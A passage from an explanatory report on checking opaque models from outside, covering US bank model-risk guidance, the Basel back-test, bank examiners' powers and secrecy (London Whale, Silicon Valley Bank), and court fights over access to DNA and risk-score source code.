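Expertise includes knowledge of the business as well as the statistics, since a model can be mathematically correct and still wrong for the loans a bank makes. Independence means that the people judging the model did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the outcome of the review. SR 11-7 noted that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan department that earns bonuses on volume has little reason to complain about a score that approves too many people. The 2011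 guidance suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The agencies dropped that suggestion in 2026 and now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

Standing is the hardest condition to judge from outside, because an organisation chart can show a senior validation team whose advice nobody takes. SR 11-7 sensibly suggested looking for a record of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

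A validator has less power over a vendor's model, because she cannot order another company to correct its formula. She can only press her bank to stop using the model, limit it to customers for whom it works, or adjust its scores. In 2000 the OCC advised banks evaluating vendor models to consider how easily errors in the software could be corrected.

### What replaces the missing code

The 2011 guidance set out what banks should demand from vendors and what banks should do themselves. SR 26-2 covers vendors in two paragraphs.

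| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor built the model | The bank should require developmental evidence explaining the components, design and intended use | Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design and development data |
| Test results | The vendor should provide results showing that the product works, and state its limits and assumptions | Sound practice includes understanding the model's performance; no separate request to the vendor |
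| Missing code | The bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but the principles still apply |
| Performance in use | The vendor should monitor it and tell clients; the bank should also analyse its own outcomes | Sound practice includes monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank should have a contingency plan | No mention |

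Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs, so a bank with only black-box access can do it. SR 11-7 recommended varying inputs one at a time and several at once, and trying extreme values. A tester who changed the postcode and job length together would find the first section's hidden penalty, which applied only to people with less than two years in their job.

Benchmarking means comparing the model with another model or another source of data. A bank could run the same applicants through a second credit scoring model and investigate those the two models rank very differently. An applicant with an excellent credit bureau score and −115 from the vendor would lead the bank towards the fault in the missed-payments box. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence because both may have learned from the same flawed records. SR 11-7 warned banks not to take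 false comfort from such agreement.

In SR 11-7 (2011), regulators accepted that vendors might withhold code and implementation details, and they named two methods for compensating for the missing information. In SR 26-2 (2026), they extended this to data and methodology, but the vendor section mentions neither method. Sound practice includes understanding a model's design and development data, which the vendor may withhold. Under SR 11-7, a bank could at least tell a reluctant vendor that regulators expected the bank to obtain this evidence. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach to vendors as a lighter touch and advises banks that depend heavily on outside models to think carefully before giving up contingency plans.

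### The Basel back-test

For some models, a tester can learn a good deal from outputs and later events alone. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national regulators to apply, published such a test in *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). It applies to models that banks use to estimate how much they could lose on their trading. Those estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank gains if its model is too optimistic. The test works as follows:

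1. Each day the model produces a loss estimate that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days.
2. The bank compares the estimate with that day's trading result and records an "exception" if the loss was larger.
3. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions over the previous twelve months, or about 250 trading days.

A correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. The number varies by luck, and if each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

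P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The committee called zero to four exceptions the green zone, five to nine the yellow zone, and ten or more the red zone. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which contains the current version of the test and calls the middle zone amber.

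| Zone | Correct model (exceptions on 1% of days) | Exceptions on 2% of days | Exceptions on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (0–4) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow (5–9) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red (10 or more) | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone by chance about one time in nine. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more inaccurate models but also fail more correct ones. If a single exception were enough to fail a model, 91.9% of correct models would fail. The committee concluded that no single threshold could keep both errors low, so it created a middle zone where supervisors ask the bank for more information before they act.

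These errors involve a lot of money. If trading results follow a normal curve, a correct loss estimate is nearly 25% larger than one that losses exceed on 3% of days. The committee's current rules multiply a bank's modelled capital requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2.00 in the red zone. This gives a bank a financial reason to fix a failing model, even if the supervisor does not know what is wrong with it.

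Even this simple test requires a careful choice of outcome. Fee income can offset trading losses and so hide a faulty model, while trades made during the day can produce exceptions even when the model is sound. Banks must now count exceptions against both their actual results and the results they would have had from holding the previous day's positions unchanged, and the higher count determines the zone.

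The method works because exceptions are fairly common. Suppose a bank instead wanted to test an estimate of the loss it should exceed on one day in 1,000. A correct model would average 0.25 exceptions in 250 days, and in 78% of years it would produce none. A model that produced exceptions five times as often would still produce none in 29% of years. If the supervisor failed any model with two or more exceptions, only 2.6% of correct models would fail, but the bad model would pass 64% of the time. The supervisor would need about ten years of data to get as much information as the Basel test provides in one year, and by then the bank would probably have changed its model and its business.

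Assuming that days are independent makes the problem worse, because large losses tend to cluster in a crisis. A quiet year may contain hardly any information about the events that could ruin the bank. SR 11-7 advised banks to count exceptions, check whether they cluster, and test models under extreme conditions. For rare disasters, a validator has to rely more on the model's design and assumptions, which a vendor is most likely to withhold.

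### What the 2026 guidance no longer demands

SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, and Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this left banks unsure how examiners would treat departures from it. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated a purchased score now has to show that the omission was unsafe or illegal. This is still possible, since the OCC warned in 2000 that relying on unvalidated models could be unsafe and unsound, and its 1997 guidance explained that Regulation B requires lenders to review the performance of statistical credit scores periodically.

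The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or do unusual business. In 2017, the FDIC set its threshold at $1 billion, with a similar exception. Smaller banks have fewer specialists, so they probably depend most on what vendors tell them.

The definition of a model is also narrower. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the invented lender's managers had made up the points in its scoring formula, the formula might now fall outside the guidance, even though it would decide who got a loan. A scorecard built from repayment data would presumably still count as a model.

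The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including the kind that many lenders use for credit scores.

### The dispute over the change

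Banks had complained about the cost of the old regime, and Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive. In its April 2026 news release, the OCC presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the larger risks. This reasoning has some merit, because a yearly review of a minor forecasting tool takes up staff who could be testing the model that sets credit limits. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley argues that SR 11-7 was meant to guard against the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. He defends the exclusion of generative AI, arguing that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and noting that banks' other obligations still apply.

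Critics reply that the agencies left out the systems that banks least understand. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to control AI agents. The speed of change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a poor reason to exclude generative AI from general principles such as effective challenge. Before the change, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs already validated generative models by default, including assistants such as Copilot, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. This shows large banks considered the work feasible, but not that it found the important faults.

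The argument for flexibility is weakest for vendor models. When regulators expected every bank to ask for test results and developmental evidence, a vendor had to prepare them once and could give them to all its clients. Without that expectation, each bank has to bargain for the evidence separately, and a small bank may not get it.

Political pressure has since shifted toward tighter oversight. In September 2026 state attorneys general asked Congress to tighten control of AI in finance, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The next month the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The federal agencies had promised in April to ask the public for information about banks'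 use of AI, but had still not done so in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Examiners have received new instructions before banks have received new guidance. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later in the year, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems and their use in credit decisions. It covers model risk, vendors, testing and independent challenge, so a national bank that lets a vendor's AI agent decide on loans should again expect an examiner to ask how it checked the product.

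## Bank supervisors: full access with secret findings

Government examiners review how banks manage their models, and at the largest US banks many of them work inside the bank all year. They can demand almost any record, including those the bank would never show a customer or a competitor. The public does not normally learn what they find. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared AI evaluators with bank supervisors, so it matters how well this arrangement has worked in banking.

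### What resident examiners can demand and order

Resident examiners work full time at one bank but answer to their agency. At a national bank, an OCC examiner-in-charge leads the team and reports to the agency's large-bank division. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent company through one of its twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Reserve Bank formally decides the company's ratings, but in practice it agrees on them with Board staff in Washington, according to the Federal Reserve.

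Since the National Bank Act of 1864, examiners have had the power to examine all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. They can read board minutes, trading positions, internal audits and model validation reports, and a bank cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Other laws make it safer for the bank to comply. A bank that gives examiners a privileged legal memo keeps the privilege against everyone else, and a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime. Under the Bank Service Company Act, regulators can also examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. An examiner may therefore be able to demand material about a vendor's model that the bank itself has failed to get.

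A bank cannot choose its individual examiners or cut their pay. However, the OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank that dislikes its regulator can sometimes switch to another by changing its charter.

Examiners can respond to a problem with increasing force:

| Step | What it does | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Tells the bank to fix a problem | No |
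| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Tells it to fix a more serious or urgent problem at once | No |
| Lower rating | Can block acquisitions and raise deposit insurance premiums | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Commits the board to a list of repairs, informally | Usually not |
| Formal order or fine | Binds the bank legally; agencies can also remove officers | Usually |

### Why even the bank may not publish the findings

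Examination reports, ratings and letters between a bank and its examiners are confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) defines the term as generally covering records that the bank examination privilege protects. That privilege lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions in a lawsuit unless a judge overrides it for good cause.

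The findings belong to the agency, even when the bank holds a copy. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) explains that under the current rules a bank needs prior approval to disclose them, with some exceptions, and that the rules suggest criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Unlike the owner of a trade secret, who is free to reveal it, a bank may not advertise even a good rating. If banks could do so, customers would suspect that any bank that stayed silent had a poor one.

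The OCC justifies secrecy on the ground that banks and examiners speak more candidly when nobody else is listening. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), a federal appeals court found that Congress exempted bank examination records from the Freedom of Information Act partly because it feared that frank criticism of a bank could cause a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can fail if depositors fear it will and withdraw their money, even if it could have repaid everyone eventually. This argument does not apply to a company that sells credit scores or AI models, because it takes no deposits. The candour argument might apply, since even an examiner with full legal powers depends on the company's staff to tell her which records to request.

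Agencies punish leaks of confidential supervisory documents. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained such documents from a colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's state regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012, traders in its London branch built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on these positions. Other traders called one of the office's traders the London Whale, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

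In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, the kind of loss estimate that the Basel back-test checks. The bank temporarily raised the limit and, at the end of the month, approved a new model. The office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become safer. This gave the traders room under the limit, and by the end of March they had increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion.

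The new model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that one of them mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. A move from 100 to 110 therefore counted as 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). The error probably lowered the risk figure, though the task force could not establish by how much or when the error had entered the calculation. The task force also found that the bank's model reviewers had done only limited back-testing and had felt pressure to approve the model quickly, nine months after SR 11-7 had called for objective challenge.

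The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but according to the subcommittee, JPMorgan left the portfolio out of routine reports, told the OCC in January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, and answered questions with general assurances. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* relays the subcommittee's finding that managers also pressed traders to understate the losses by some $660 million over several months.

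But the examiners had received enough to become suspicious. The bank had sent them reports showing that it was breaking its own risk limits, which the subcommittee found it did more than 330 times in four months. They also knew about the new model. At the Senate hearing in March 2013, OCC officials said they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag, as Mother Jones reported. An examiner could have asked why the measured risk had halved overnight without seeing any code. She could also have demanded the validation report and had someone check the spreadsheets.

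The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for failing to notice that some monthly reports had not arrived, and for accepting the bank's assurances after newspapers wrote about the trades in April. The OCC issued a formal order in January 2013 and fined the bank $300 million that September, both after the trading losses had occurred.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The examiners of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) knew far more about their bank's problems. SVB served technology companies and their investors, and its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. SVB failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, written by staff who had not supervised SVB but had full access to the records. It also released supervisory material it would normally keep secret, because it considered the events exceptional. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA,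 supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) puts the release at more than two dozen documents.

The Federal Reserve found that when the bank failed, it and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable firms. Twelve were MRIAs, and the oldest dated from June 2019. More than a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money, and had been open since November 2021. Only one concerned interest rate risk modelling, and supervisors did not issue it until November 2022.

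Rising interest rates turned SVB's weaknesses into losses because the bank had put deposits into long-term bonds, which fell in value as rates rose. SVB had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it got back under the limit by changing an assumption about how long deposits would stay.

Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds that lose about $5 if rates rise by one percentage point. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the longer it expects to keep them, the larger the gain. If it assumes a gain of $2, its net loss is $3. If it assumes that depositors will stay longer and the gain is $4, its net loss on the same bonds and deposits is only $1.

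The supervisors had seen the problem. They identified weaknesses in SVB's management of interest rate risk in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but passed them on only as advice. They were slow with the other findings too:

- They rated SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeated criticism of its risk management. Their first downgrade of any kind in that period came in August 2022.
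- From July 2022 the parent repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The review concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an MRIA, but supervisors treated it as an operational matter.
- They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

Federal Reserve Board staff, who oversee the San Francisco Fed's supervisors, noticed little wrong. In 2022 they rated its programme for large banks "Strong", the top grade, and praised the team that handled SVB, according to the Federal Reserve.

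Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, the day after SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Keeping the 31 findings secret did not prevent a run. Publishing the liquidity findings in 2021 might have caused a run then, or it might have led companies to move some of their uninsured money while the bank could still pay, and pushed its managers to act.

Accounts differ on why the supervisors waited. The Federal Reserve's review attributes the delay partly to a change in policy after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum on its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Davis Polk notes that the separate review by the Fed's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon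 Valley Bank* (2023), does not blame a less assertive culture, and considers that review more independent and less rushed. The inspector general's recommendations include telling supervisors to weigh forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. On either account, the supervisors had the information and legal power to act sooner.

### The dispute at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve had received a similar diagnosis 14 years earlier. In 2009 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described examiners who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and weakened their conclusions to reach consensus. Some interviewees spoke of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry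 it regulates. The report became public only because the commission that investigated the crisis later released it.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. In her 2013 lawsuit, she said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and had fired her when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in which her colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank.

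The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. It also argued that several people should test an examiner's view before it becomes the institution's finding. That is reasonable, because one examiner can be wrong, and her superiors thought Goldman did have a policy, though a weak one. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley denied that his staff were too close to the banks and described a supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer.

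A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2014 because the whistleblower statute required Segarra to have reported a violation of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance on compliance did not count as either. The court therefore never decided whether she was right about Goldman, and outsiders could not check because the examination file was confidential. Beim's account of slow consensus, which does not depend on her case, closely resembles what the Federal Reserve's own review found in San Francisco in 2023.

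### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since drawn a different lesson from SVB, which is that examiners spend too much time on paperwork. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit MRAs mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The next month the Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over procedures and documentation. SVB's list of findings gives this view some support, since only one was about interest rates and far more were about computer access. But a higher threshold for criticism could delay warnings, and supervisors at SVB were already waiting for more evidence.

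Banks had a new reason to worry about full access in April 2025, when the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email system and accessed sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and BNY temporarily restricted what they sent the agency electronically. In a July 2026 joint statement with the other two agencies, the FDIC promised to tell affected banks about any material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this.

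The FDIC and the OCC also proposed to loosen the secrecy rules in the summer of 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026) calls the FDIC's proposal its first major update in roughly three decades. The OCC's proposal would let banks share findings without approval in six circumstances, including disclosure to affiliates and to American service providers that sign confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). A bank could then more easily tell the vendor of a credit score what examiners had found wrong with the score.

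The OCC's proposal would also remove references to criminal penalties. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* adds that trade associations and nonprofits could receive anonymised findings and publish them in aggregate. The restrictions would not cover records that a bank made for its own business purposes.

ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that banks could "publicly share" supervisory information under the OCC's plan, but the recipients the law firms describe are mostly business partners and other agencies. The plan would also end heightened confidentiality for some information after 25 years, but borrowers would probably have repaid their loans before they could learn whether examiners had criticised their lender's scoring model.

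## Courts: secrecy upheld, and disclosure under protective order

A criminal defendant's claim to examine the software that prosecutors use against him is stronger than a borrower's claim to examine a credit score. The US Constitution guarantees him a meaningful opportunity to present a complete defence, and he can hire an expert to look for faults. The judge can keep the software confidential by issuing a protective order, which lets named people see secret material but forbids them to share it.

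Most American courts that have faced the question have let owners keep their code from defendants. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division counted eighteen courts that had refused to allow an independent review of one DNA program, TrueAllele. The New Jersey judges ordered a review anyway, partly because experts had found a serious flaw in a similar program that New York City had already used in thousands of prosecutions.

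### A secret DNA program in *People v. Chubbs*

Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh, makes TrueAllele to analyse DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary methods, such as traces from several people on the grip of a gun. With a clean sample from one person, an analyst measures a pair of DNA fragments at each of a set of locations, or loci, and compares the results with the suspect's. In a mixture, different people's fragments overlap, some fragments fail to show up, and the laboratory process can create false ones. TrueAllele and its rivals, known as probabilistic genotyping software, use simulations to weigh the possible explanations, and report a likelihood ratio:

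LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

In one federal case in Pennsylvania, the ratio was 21.4 trillion, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Jurors will probably treat such a number as conclusive, but it depends on how the programmers chose to handle missing and false fragments. The code contains the full record of those choices.

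Prosecutors in Los Angeles County wanted to use TrueAllele against Martell Chubbs, who was accused of a 1977 killing. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the source code, but an appeals court reversed the order on 9 January 2015, according to *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings. California lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it in court unless secrecy would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The appeals court held that Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code to test the program. This standard is hard to meet because a defendant has to explain what he would learn from code he has not read.

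The decision also relied on weak authority. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), the first court to consider TrueAllele accepted that scientists could validate a program without its code, and cited two peer-reviewed studies, both co-written by Cybergenetics co-founder Mark Perlin. Later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, relied on *Foley* without further inquiry, and the New Jersey Appellate Division called the result a "house of cards".

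### *State v. Loomis* and the warnings to judges

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received Loomis's results from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a person will reoffend. The results were three bar charts on a scale of one to ten.

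The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision, as Chan, in *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*, recounts. Loomis appealed on three due process grounds:

- He could not check whether the score was accurate, because the company kept its method secret.
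- The score described how groups of similar people behaved, and he had a right to an individual sentence.
- The program took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score because it came from public records and his own answers. It also accepted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without COMPAS, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate.

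The court's reasoning about inputs is unconvincing because Loomis could correct a wrong conviction date but not a wrong weighting. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the lawyers could give the court few answers about how COMPAS worked, so the judges were approving a tool they did not understand either.

The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and has to explain the other factors that support the sentence. Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must also include these warnings:

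1. Because the company treats its method as a trade secret, nobody can tell the judge how the program weighs the factors.
2. The program compares the defendant with a national sample, and no one had yet completed a study to check it against Wisconsin's population.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. Its users need to monitor it and adjust it as populations change.
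5. Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. Outsiders' statistical tests of COMPAS address that question better, and they require only its scores and later arrest records.

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review his case. The justices sought the views of the solicitor general, the federal government's lawyer before the Court, but declined to hear the case in 2017. Their refusal created no national rule, so other states can decide differently.

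### Wexler's argument against a trade secret privilege

*Chubbs* depended on an evidentiary privilege for trade secrets, which about two-thirds of US states have written into their evidence rules, according to the law blog Written Description. Wexler argued in her 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege at all. She wrote that it keeps defendants from testing the evidence against them, and that the history of trade secret law does not support applying it in criminal cases. She also thought it unnecessary, because judges already use protective orders for sensitive material such as medical records and can do the same for code.

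Her comparison with ordinary trade secret law is especially persuasive. An owner who sues a former employee usually needs some evidence that the employee took the secret or is about to, whereas one who invokes the privilege can withhold code from a defence expert because of a general risk of leaks, with no evidence about that expert. In an earlier summary of her argument, published by Data & Society, Wexler wrote that withholding such information "mischaracterizes due process as a business competition".

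Chan proposes a narrower reform that would keep the algorithm a trade secret but remove that protection from training data, performance statistics and descriptions of the method. This would have given Loomis much of what he wanted. It would help a defendant less when the program does not work as described, because an expert can discover the difference only by examining the program itself.

### The vendors' replies

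Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a leaked copy of his code would be valuable to them. Cybergenetics has warned that publicly releasing confidential code "can wreck an innovative company". This is a sound objection to publication, but Pickett had asked for confidential access. The Appellate Division noted that courts across the country often order disclosure of source code under protective orders in civil lawsuits.

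The company also argues that secrecy rewards innovation. According to Written Description, Wexler responds that defendants are unlikely to be business rivals, so keeping the code from them does little to protect a company's market. Cybergenetics also had patents on the program, but the patents did not disclose the source code.

Vendors have a better argument about validation. Cybergenetics says that it publishes its underlying algorithms, shares test results and lets either side in a case try its program, TrueAllele. It argues that testers learn whether software works by running it, and that reading the code adds nothing. By 2021 the company, crime laboratories or both had conducted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. In many of them, technicians mixed the DNA themselves, so the testers knew whose it was and could count how often the program implicated the wrong person.

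Such tests can reveal a lot, but in practice they cannot check very large likelihood ratios. If a program calculates correctly, the ratio averages no more than 1 among people who did not contribute to a sample, so at most one in *x* of them can score *x* or higher. If a laboratory compares 100,000 non-contributors with its test mixtures and many more than 100 get a ratio above 1,000, something is wrong. To check a ratio of 21.4 trillion this way, the laboratory would need trillions of comparisons. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty when they back-test a bank's estimate of very rare losses.

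The New Jersey judges made the related point that technicians can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. They also doubted that the studies were independent. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh.

Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, added that software can handle every tested sample correctly and still fail on one that differs slightly. They considered flaws virtually certain in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code, based on an average of six flaws per thousand lines. That average implies about a thousand flaws, but it doesn't measure how many would change a result. Upturn, a technology policy group, observed that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies, so none of them could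 have caught a mistake introduced by the latest changes.

### *US v. Johnson*: a hidden function in New York's program

New York City's medical examiner had its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and fought to keep the code secret. In 2016 the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the office to give the defence access under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, examined the code.

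Adams found a function that, without notifying the user, removed some loci from the calculation when the frequencies of certain DNA variants added up to more than 0.97. Neither the office's publications nor its validation records described the function. Removing a locus can greatly change the result. For example, if three loci had likelihood ratios of 20, 30 and 0.01, the program would multiply them to get 6, which is weak evidence against the suspect. Without the third locus, which points strongly towards his innocence, it would get 600.

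The Markup quotes a finding that the function tended "to overestimate the likelihood of guilt". The size of the effect would have varied from case to case. FST had passed several validation studies, although the programmers may have added the function after at least one of them. If so, retesting every new version might also have revealed the change, but nobody outside the office could have known there was a new version to test.

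The public learned of all this because the judge later lifted the protective order. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published it on GitHub, a website for sharing software, so that anyone could check Adams's work. The medical examiner's office replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program.

STRmix supports the argument for code review less clearly. Its makers acknowledged errors that affected 60 cases in Australia, and Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios. But a newspaper report that the court cited suggested that the new and old figures appeared to match. Prosecutors also showed that testers had discovered the errors by running the program, before anyone found them in the code. STRmix (2021) objected that several briefs in the New Jersey case misdescribed its software.

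### *State v. Pickett*: code for the defence, but not for the public

On 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask but did not work on the samples from the gun. TrueAllele linked him to the gun as well.

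New Jersey courts had not used TrueAllele before, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. After Perlin testified for two days, the defence asked for the source code. The judge refused in June 2020 (Superior Court of New Jersey, *Motion to Compel Opinion and Order*, 2020). He accepted that the company had thoroughly tested the program, and noted that a defence expert could view the code at the prosecutor's office and take notes.

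The Appellate Division reversed him in February 2021. It held that if prosecutors rely on novel DNA software, a defendant who shows a particular need can examine the code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the owner's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett had submitted a 24-page declaration from Adams explaining what he would look for and why. In an earlier case about ballistics software, the same court had found an order for disclosure premature because the defendant offered no such evidence.

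This rule solves part of the problem in *Chubbs*, since an expert can explain why code in general needs checking without knowing what this code contains. But the defendant has to find and pay such an expert before the judge decides. The court also relied on *State v. Chun* (2008). In that case, New Jersey's highest court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors in it.

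Three weeks later a federal judge in Pittsburgh followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Ellis*. The judge found the DNA evidence central to the case and ordered disclosure, although the government had argued that the code was a trade secret and that the defence did not need it (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021).

### What a protective order says

Before the appeal, Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code under an NDA. The trial court, the Superior Court of New Jersey, later issued its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, dated 1 March 2021. Cybergenetics withdrew some of its demands during negotiations, including the surrender of notes, but the NDA's original terms show how much a contract can differ from a court order.

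| Subject | Cybergenetics' original NDA | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | An expert who does not develop competing software and has no commercial, research or employment interest in it | Lawyers and approved experts; no expert who has worked for a party or a competitor, or expects to |
| Machine and place | A stand-alone computer, at a time and place the company chooses | A secured computer with no internet, in business hours, at the office of the owner's lawyer or an agreed place |
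| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | The owner may watch, but only to prevent copying |
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes only, which the expert must surrender | No electronic copies; printouts of limited portions for reports and court papers |
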